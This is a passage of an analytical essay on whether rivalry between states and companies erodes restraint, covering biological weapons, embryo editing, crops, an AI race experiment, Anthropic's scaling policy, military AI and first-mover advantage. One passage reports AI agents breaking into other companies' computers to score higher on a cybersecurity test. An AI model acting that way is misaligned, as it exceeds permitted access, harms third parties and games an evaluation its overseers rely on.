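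Much of this disagreement depends on whether an attacker could control the weapon. Suppose a state would gain 2 from a secret attack, lose 10 if the victim retaliated, and lose 20 if the epidemic spread back to its own people. If the victim has a 10 per cent chance of identifying the attacker and the disease has a 50 per cent chance of spreading back, the expected loss is 1 from retaliation and 10 from the epidemic. The attack is therefore a bad idea, even though the attacker would probably escape punishment. If engineering cut the chance of the disease spreading back to 2 per cent, the total expected loss would fall to 1.4, which is less than the gain from attacking.

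Biberman may be right that retaliation is a weak deterrent but still overstate the danger from highly contagious germs. In Paxton's collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that a germ that could cause a pandemic is useless to any state because nobody can contain it. Weapons that do not spread from person to person are a more serious worry. Cross and Carus expect governments to be tempted by assassinations, sabotage, and attacks on crops or livestock, where being hard to trace is an advantage.

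The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and governments are still discussing whether to add a way to check compliance. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, 2025). By the end of the August 2026 session, negotiators had five days of talks left to finish their recommendations for a 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had made progress on a body to review new science, but still disagreed sharply about when a country may refuse to export biological materials and equipment.

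The American government has also held back some research without waiting for a treaty. In May 2025 Trump suspended federal funding for experiments that could make dangerous germs more harmful or contagious. In 2026 he rejected a slowdown in AI because it might end the country's lead. Supporters of the suspension could point to the COVID-19 pandemic and the suspicion that it began in a laboratory, and few people thought the experiments would make the United States richer or stronger.

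### Edited children

A person who grows from an edited embryo can pass the change on to children, unlike a patient whose blood or liver cells are edited. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The edits were meant to protect the girls from HIV by disabling the CCR5 gene. A third edited child was born the next year.

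China had an opportunity to lead the world in heritable human genome editing, but its government stopped the work. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been punishable by up to seven years in prison under China's criminal code. In 2024, the science ministry issued ethical guidelines that rule out clinical research on heritable changes.

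Other governments did not respond to the births by competing to produce edited babies. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan to produce more, but Russia's health ministry called it premature. *CRISPR and new genetic-engineering techniques*, a study of how gene editing could affect the nuclear balance, notes that the European Union already barred gene therapy trials that alter a participant's heritable DNA. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries, of which 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. None of the 96 expressly permitted it.

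The strongest pressure to go further now comes from private companies. In 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe enough to prevent inherited disease. Its backers included Sam Altman, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries with possible exceptions. Another new company, Manhattan Genomics, wants to correct disease genes in embryos. Neither company can readily offer embryo editing to patients in the United States, because since the end of 2015 Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

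In May 2025, three associations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on creating gene-edited children. They argued that the methods were unsafe and that there was no accepted medical need for them. They may also have wanted to protect their field, since a scandal over babies harmed by editing could turn the public against treatments that edit only a patient's body cells.

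There is no clear case of a government relaxing its ban because a rival had done so. The closest to a relaxation is a 2015 British law that lets doctors replace an embryo's faulty mitochondria, small structures that carry a little of their own DNA. Parliament passed it to help families with severe inherited disease. In 2024, new South African research guidelines appeared to allow gene-edited children, and legal scholars argued over whether national law still forbade them, but the dispute had little to do with foreign competition. Companies could create competitive pressure by moving to the country with the loosest rules, as some already do with other fertility treatments.

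### Whether one adopter would draw in others

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that countries would abandon restraint once genetic enhancement, which makes healthy people more capable, proved successful. If one country encouraged parents to select or edit embryos for higher intelligence and the results began to show, countries that held back would risk falling behind in science, business and war, and would have strong reasons to follow. A near-universal ban would therefore offer weak protection, because one adopter could start the process.

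Officials have already made similar arguments about soldiers. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had tested members of its armed forces in the hope of enhancing their abilities biologically, but he published no evidence. That month the French defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France would accept devices that soldiers wear but not genetic changes to their bodies. She added that others might not have the same scruples and that France had to prepare. Fear of a rival had led France to study the subject, but not to adopt genetic changes.

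The main weakness in Bostrom's argument is that children grow up slowly. Suppose a government began successfully editing one birth in ten today. Thirty years later, the edited people old enough to work would be between 20 and 29, about ten of the 45 age groups in a workforce aged 20 to 64. Even if each age group were the same size, edited people would make up only a little over 2 per cent of workers. A rival would have decades to watch the results before deciding whether to copy the programme.

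The first step is also difficult, because thousands of genes each have a small effect on intelligence and changing one can have several effects. Experiments on mice suggest that disabling CCR5 may improve memory, and some scientists wondered whether the Chinese twins had been enhanced by accident, but nobody has shown that they were. A government that wanted a more capable population could get faster and more reliable results from schools, nutrition or immigration.

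Parents, however, may want to use genetic selection whether or not it gives their country an advantage. American companies already sell tests that rank IVF embryos by genetic risk of disease, and some include predictions of intelligence. If these tests came to work well, parents might choose embryos to help their children compete for good schools and jobs, and governments might accept this to please voters. The result would be a kind of race, but rivalry between states would have done little to start it.

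### Crops and the biotechnology industry

Competition has had a much clearer effect on the rules for commercial biotechnology. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, reported that China had made the industry a strategic priority for twenty years and was moving quickly towards dominance. It thought the United States had about three years to respond. The commission recommended that Congress spend at least $15 billion over five years, help American companies innovate faster and take steps to slow China. It also warned that China could use its biotechnology for military purposes. That month, the State Department also reported that China's armed forces were using AI in biological research with possible military applications, according to The Washington Times (2025).

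The commission asked for simpler regulatory routes to market and for exemptions for products that regulators already understood well. These requests show rivalry with China becoming a reason for lighter rules. They are not by themselves evidence of recklessness, because exempting a familiar kind of plant from repeated reviews may not reduce safety at all. Biberman objects that it is not enough to "out-innovate" competitors, and that the United States has to advance without setting off a genetic arms race.

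The European Union has also changed its position, citing competitiveness as one reason. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited crops came under the Union's strict rules for genetically modified organisms, which few crops had ever passed. In July 2023 the European Commission proposed to exempt plants whose changes could also have arisen through ordinary breeding. It hoped this would lead to crops that need less pesticide and withstand drought, and make European farming and food companies more competitive in world markets. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, and the Council also said the new rules would improve both competitiveness and sustainability.

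Argentina had already adopted a lighter procedure for some edited crops in 2015, and the United States, Japan, China and England followed in various forms. European breeders and scientists could cite these precedents. They also had a scientific argument, since a small edit can be indistinguishable from a natural mutation, which makes it hard to justify regulating the two differently. Officials' stated aim of competitiveness therefore shows that they thought competitiveness would persuade people, but not how much it influenced the result. The agreement also kept the stricter rules for edited plants that tolerate weedkillers, and organic farmers may not use any edited plants.

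Resistance to older genetically modified crops lasted surprisingly long. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. For more than two decades most European countries grew almost none, although they imported large amounts of modified soya to feed animals. China spent heavily on research into such crops but approved the first modified maize and soya varieties for wide commercial planting only in the 2020s, partly because much of the public distrusted them. Europe and China could wait because falling behind in seeds cost them money and made them somewhat dependent on imports but did not threaten their survival.

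### What separates the three

| | Military value | Speed of payoff | Moral aversion | Ease of concealment | Whether restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | Low in most wars, higher for covert attacks | Years | Very strong | Easy, even for a large programme | In most states, with the Soviet Union the great exception |
| **Edited children** | Speculative | Two decades or more | Strong | Easy for a few births, hard for a large part of a population | So far, in every state |
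| **Edited crops and industry** | Mostly indirect | A few years | Moderate and declining | Little reason to hide | For a time, then rules loosened |

Ease of concealment explains the least. Biological weapons are among the easiest to hide, so they would be common if states broke rules whenever they could do so unseen. Secrecy helps to explain why the Soviet violation lasted so long, but not why so few other states did the same.

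Moral aversion fits the pattern better, since restraint held more firmly for biological weapons and gene-edited babies than for crops. It also leads governments that break the weapons ban to hide it almost always, so they cannot openly threaten anyone with the weapons. But aversion did not stop Soviet leaders, who publicly condemned germ warfare and accused the United States of it while building the largest programme in the world. Cross and Carus think states accepted the ban mainly because it covered weapons they did not want. In Paxton's collection, Michelle Bentley argues that experts have neglected the moral taboo and that governments should build policy around it.

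How much leaders expect to gain, and how soon, is the best single explanation for whether states deploy a technology or hold back. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same biological weapons options, were subject to the same treaty, and both had nuclear arms. Nixon thought germ weapons were of little use, while influential people in Moscow thought genetic engineering would make them valuable. Expected gain also explains why states have pursued engineered crops, which can earn money within a few years, and why they have not raced to edit children, who would be of no use to an army or an economy for decades.

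How much aversion contributes to restraint is harder to judge, because in two of the three cases the uses that people find most repugnant also offer states the least. A treatment that made adult soldiers markedly stronger or more alert within months would separate the two influences, because it would be valuable to states and repugnant to many people. An army could also give it to a small unit secretly.

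## Evidence from AI companies, governments and armies

The history of railways, crops and germ weapons shows whether governments went ahead with a technology, but offers little evidence of how careful they were. The evidence about AI is more direct, because researchers have staged races between volunteers, and companies, governments and armies have publicly explained many of their decisions. Some suspicion of those explanations is reasonable, since a company that wants to drop an expensive precaution has good reason to blame its rivals.

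### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose a safe step, which moved the company forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5 and immediately earned 1.4 more points. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who went further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

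A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe steps multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a player who took unsafe steps in a third of the rounds faced a 20 per cent risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people who liked to gamble in a separate task would take more unsafe steps. Neither prediction held. The 10 per cent group, which they added later, played unsafe somewhat more often. But the three groups played at different times, so they may have differed in other ways.

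The rules of the game make the first failure less surprising. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who does the same can expect 59 points. Taking one unsafe step breaks the tie and raises the expected score to about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 99 points if it is 90 per cent. A player who worked this out would take that step in either group.

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the rival would raise a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe to about 65 per cent. Players who were behind also took more risks. When both had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of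 an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

The second pattern is fragile. It was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis, and it disappeared when players had just taken an unsafe step themselves. The first is more robust, but in the planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link with the rival's last move was about half as strong and narrowly missed significance.

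The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to be careless. Because only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, someone who was sure to lose could collect 1.4 extra points for every unsafe step at no risk. A company or country losing a real race has no such protection, since its AI could still cause a disaster.

Every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group who developed the technology alone, the experiment cannot show whether competition itself makes people less careful. The players were also in a very different position from a government. They risked only their own winnings, could not negotiate, and could earn a bonus of at most £5. The habit of copying a rival is the finding most likely to carry over to states, because people do much the same in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, and Jervis expected it of governments. The experiment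 does not indicate how strong the habit would be in a cabinet or a general staff.

Han also helped develop the simulations that produced the "innovation zone", and received money for this research from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Neither fact explains the results, since the study reports that its main predictions failed.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts ranked competition among the five most severe of 24 risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions. But the description they received already stated that racing made developers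 more likely to release unsafe systems, so their answers show how bad they thought the consequences would be and are not independent evidence that racing has this effect.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company weakening a safety commitment and citing competition as a reason. In September 2023 it published a policy committing it to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The company now lists some precautions it will take regardless of what others do, and some it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

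Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company was therefore responding to what it expected its rivals to do, which in game theory corresponds to a low estimate of *p*, the probability that the other side will hold back.

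In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had little to do with rival companies. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth. Some safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to implement, since RAND had judged the strongest standard of security "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would have had the same problems with testing and security, but could have waited longer for solutions.

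The change was also smaller than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the old policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. The company also kept all the safeguards it already had. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did not match them, whereas under the new one it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

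Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also thought the old pledge gave the company a reason to deny that a model was dangerous, because admitting it would have been expensive. They came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Under the new policy, Anthropic will still delay in two cases. If it has or will soon have a model that could do the work of a large research team, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. If only one rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a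 similar cost, Anthropic will try to copy it but will not necessarily delay.

Under the policy, Anthropic promises no delay in a close race against careless rivals, the case in which the model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts the least safety. The company revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

Competition has also spread precautions from one company to another. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this happens. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

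Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures for it. Some later policies may have been prompted more by laws in California, New York and the European Union, which now require companies to publish such frameworks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that companies copy each other's good practices but objects that they also copy each other's speed. A company that stays near the front to set an example therefore gives its rivals a reason to move faster.

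### Calls for a slowdown and a six-week delay

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together. The statement deserves some weight because it comes from people involved in the competition, though the signatories were self-selected and were advocating a policy.

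An accident had already slowed OpenAI. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of other companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI still had the same competitors, so competition did not prevent it from stopping once something had visibly gone wrong.

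Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace before September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". In September, Amodei cited the same break-in as a further reason for slowing the whole industry. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to admitting the evaluators, which does not by itself slow development.

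A few months earlier, Anthropic had floated a global mechanism for slowing AI development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said it was not "a genuine call to slow down", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Anthropic did, however, delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and make it behave as intended more reliably. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the decision on the last day of November, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei explains it.

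A six-week delay in training sets AI progress back by much less than six weeks, because researchers carry on with other work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and proposed that the law require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the forecasting model Lifland used, so their result checks Lifland's arithmetic but not the model's assumptions.

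| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| **Six-week delay in pretraining** | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| **14-day wait for each new model** | Full automation of AI research arrives 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| **60-day wait** | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, for a wait of 60–90 days | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

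A waiting period has a larger effect than its length suggests because each new model starts helping with research later, and the lost time accumulates. But none of these measures comes close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

The delay is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that competition rules out restraint, since Anthropic acted before its rivals had agreed to do the same. It is weak evidence against a milder version, in which companies take the precautions that require little sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. If so, the pause in training only coincided with the announcement. Readers of the essay cannot tell whether this happened, though outside evaluators working inside the company probably could.

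### Rival companies and rival states

The decisions of 2026 involved two races, one between companies and one between states, although companies often speak as though there were only one. In February, Anthropic justified giving up a unilateral pledge in its new policy by pointing to what other developers might do. In November, Amodei rejected a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

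The gaps between competitors suggest that a company deciding purely by its competitive position would worry more from month to month about its American rivals than its Chinese ones. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a delay really set a company back six weeks, it would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

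A government can deal with rivalry between companies in its own country by passing a law that binds all of them, so that none loses by being careful. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), this would require the companies to agree on what counts as slow enough, measured by a model's abilities, its computing power or the share of staff working on new systems. They would then need a way to check compliance, and the government would have to remove legal obstacles and enforce the agreement against any company that broke it. Some people think the president could use competition law to stop companies from coordinating at all.

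The American government has chosen not to impose such limits, citing competition with China. Rivalry between states therefore helps sustain the rivalry between companies, even though the companies' own reasons for hurrying are mostly commercial. Singer thinks China's rejection of a slowdown may not last, because Chinese companies may start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### American restrictions on AI models

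The American government has restricted AI models in the same year that it called restrictions a gift to China. On 12 June, about three weeks after President Trump cancelled the signing of an order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 article in *Lawfare*, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models returned on 1 July. An executive order signed that month set out a voluntary arrangement for the government to see top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

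Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading technology companies on 29 September, about two weeks after rejecting the companies' call for a slowdown. Its commitments are voluntary. Amodei notes that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

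The government cancelled an order in May and imposed a restriction in June. Competition with China cannot explain the change, because China was just as much of a rival in both months. Something else must have changed, such as what officials knew about the models or who had the president's attention, but the sequence of events is not enough to tell which. The June restriction does show that arguments about competition with China do not always prevent restrictions.

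Competition may still have influenced the kind of restriction the government chose. The June withdrawal and the early access to models affected deployment, and the accord concerned safety teams and audits. None of them limited how fast a company could develop its next model. Export controls can also keep technology away from foreign rivals, so a government can use them to be both cautious and competitive. The American record is consistent with a government that accepts precautions as long as they do not seem to threaten its lead.

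This pattern comes from one administration over a few months, and other explanations also fit it. Restrictions on release are easier to write and enforce than limits on the pace of research, and the technology industry lobbies hardest against rules that would slow it down. Separating these causes from the effect of foreign rivalry would require a similar government without a rival, but every other country either lacks companies as advanced as America's or has reason to fear China or the United States.

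### Autonomous targeting in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the clearest example of a threat speeding up the use of military AI. Both sides depend on small attack drones that pilots steer by radio through a video link, and each side jams the other's signals. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their target. The causes included jamming, bad weather, technical faults and pilot error.

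Some drones can guide themselves over the last stretch to a target. The pilot selects the target on a screen, and software recognises it and steers towards it even if the link to the pilot breaks. In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Units could therefore destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

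Ukraine used few AI-enhanced drones at first. Bondar reported that it bought about 10,000 in 2024, out of nearly two million drones of all kinds. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year under a Pentagon contract. That was enough for less than 1 per cent of the 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025, although Ukrainian companies were also producing similar equipment.

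There is good reason to think the link here is causal. The software solves a specific problem that the enemy created, soldiers can see within days whether it works, and Ukraine had bought few such drones before jamming became severe. The war also helped drones reach the front faster than usual, because manufacturers could change a design in response to complaints from the units using it.

Jamming pushed the armies towards autonomy, but they adopted whatever got through, and one of the most successful methods needed no AI. From 2024, Russia and then Ukraine also used drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps a human pilot in control until impact.

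The evidence from Ukraine supports the claim that an acute threat speeds up deployment, but does not settle whether it also lowers standards of care. In the systems Bondar described, people still chose the targets, and she found no fully autonomous weapons in regular use on the battlefield. The published hit rates do not show how often the software steered a drone towards the wrong vehicle or person. A guided drone may well make fewer such mistakes than one drifting out of control after losing its signal.

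### Speed and human judgement in military policy

The United States and China are not at war, and their armed forces have more time to test what they buy. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, a Pentagon directive reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary may waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon thus expected that a serious threat would leave less time for caution.

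Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, went further in an AI strategy of 9 January 2026, describing military AI as a race that the faster side would win. He told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using AI that did not behave exactly as intended. He wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He also created a board that could waive requirements not fixed by law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles.

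The strategy is a very clear official statement that rivalry justifies less caution, but it does not show how many tests the armed forces have skipped or whether accidents have increased. Rivalry is also not the only reason for cutting back on tests. In May 2025, Hegseth had cut the office that oversees the testing of major weapons from 94 staff to 46, citing the need to remove duplication and save about $300 million a year. A government might want to do that even if it had no rival.

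Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. At the end of February the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. The episode shows how a customer can use competition between suppliers to weaken one supplier's refusal. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same week, but the pledge concerned different risks, and nothing in the new policy connects it to the dispute. Leicht and Singer add that Anthropic remained one of the companies behind the government's use of advanced AI.

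Chinese policy also combines military development with calls for restraint. In October 2022, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In a December 2021 position paper, China had said that weapons must remain under human control and that people must be able to halt them at any time. In 2022 China told a United Nations meeting that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch. To meet the definition, a weapon had to be lethal, work without any human involvement, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn in ways its makers did not expect.

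Chinese officers and engineers have also written about the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied dozens of articles in Chinese military and defence-industry journals for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the writers doubted that the armed forces had enough good data, secure networks or reliable systems to use AI safely in war. This fits Jervis's description of soldiers, who have to depend on the equipment they are given. But journal articles are a poor guide to what an army will do in a crisis, and China publishes much less about its weapons and tests than the United States does.

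At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. He also thought work on responsible use was more urgent because Russia and China were moving quickly, and the Netherlands signed.

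## How much the first to develop a technology gains, and for how long

The prisoner's dilemma that Brekelmans described exists only if a state gains a lot from having a weapon before its adversaries. Models of racing represent that gain as a single number, such as *A* − *B* or *W*. In practice, the advantage has both a size and a duration, and a government that expects a large advantage to last six months should plan differently from one that expects a small advantage to last for decades.

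### The American nuclear monopoly

For four years, only the United States had the atomic bomb. It dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. The monopoly ended with the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

The United States made few political gains from its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces cut the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain of the type that had attacked Hiroshima, but none of those aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, and an airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade.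 The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin ever seriously considered one.

The United States had few atomic bombs at first, with nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the country surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun much of Western Europe. Being the only country with a technology therefore does not guarantee dominance. The case is weaker evidence about AI, because the owner of a trained model can run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas producing plutonium for more bombs took years.

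American officials disagreed about how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, expected a capable rival to catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

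Espionage was one reason the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb sooner than expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium design, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. By that estimate, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without spying, instead of four. Soviet engineers needed most of those four years to find uranium and build reactors, which stolen drawings could not provide.

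### Invention and spread

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a technology first matters less than most people think. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in nearly every industry. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that a technology changes the balance of power only once many people and companies use it. The country that spreads it fastest through its economy gains most, even if another country invented it.

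One of Ding's cases is Germany and the United States in the late nineteenth century. German universities led the world in chemistry, and German companies made most of its synthetic dyes. Yet the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and common standards for parts such as screws made it easier for one industry to use another's methods. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that by 1913 output per head was about 45 per cent higher in the United States than in Germany.

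The United States also had abundant coal, oil and farmland, a huge domestic market and millions of immigrants, so the spread of machine tools cannot explain the whole difference. Ding's theory is based on a handful of industrial revolutions, each of which took decades. The theory is a good reason to doubt that a few months' lead in AI models will decide which economy is larger in 2050, but it does not rule out a lead that lets one state disarm the others before they catch up.

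Ding's finding gives countries competing economically less reason to rush the development of new models and more reason to put existing ones to use. A country could slow its research and still gain on its economic rivals by helping hospitals, factories and offices adopt the AI it already has. China's AI+ Initiative, which emphasizes existing industries, is close to what Ding would recommend.

### When a short lead might be decisive

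Those who think AI is different from machine tools expect each generation of AI to speed up the development of the next. Rhodium Group says full recursive self-improvement, in which this happens without human help, is not yet possible but may be close. The dispute is over whether reaching that stage would give the leader a decisive advantage or whether its effects would arrive gradually.

A simple calculation shows why the answer matters. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path six months apart. If ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as able as its rival's. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that progress becomes explosive at some date. When the leader is *m* months from that date, its AI is

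(*m* + 6)/*m*

times as able as its rival's. Three years before the date, the ratio is only 1.17. Six months before, it is 2, and one month before, it is 7. The lead is still six months, but the difference in ability during those months has become enormous.

No real process can keep speeding up like this, because experiments take time and the supply of chips is limited. The leader would also have to turn its advantage into something lasting within six months, before its rival reached the same level. That might be enough time for a cyberattack but not for building an army of robots, even if AI designed the robots in a day.

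*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses an example in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all programming to outperforming the best human experts at almost every mental task. It puts the American lead at four to eight months. A rival that stayed that far behind would be between about half and four-fifths of the way through when the leader finished.

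The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argued that the critical period would probably come in 2027 or 2028, while China's main chipmaker, SMIC, was still behind the leading manufacturers. Anthropic, which favours tighter controls on chips, has described two possible scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has protected its advantage in computing power, and in the other, Chinese companies have used gaps in the controls to catch up. In both organisations' accounts, the size of the lead depends mainly on chips, which are much harder to steal or copy than software.

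### Why nuclear deterrents might survive

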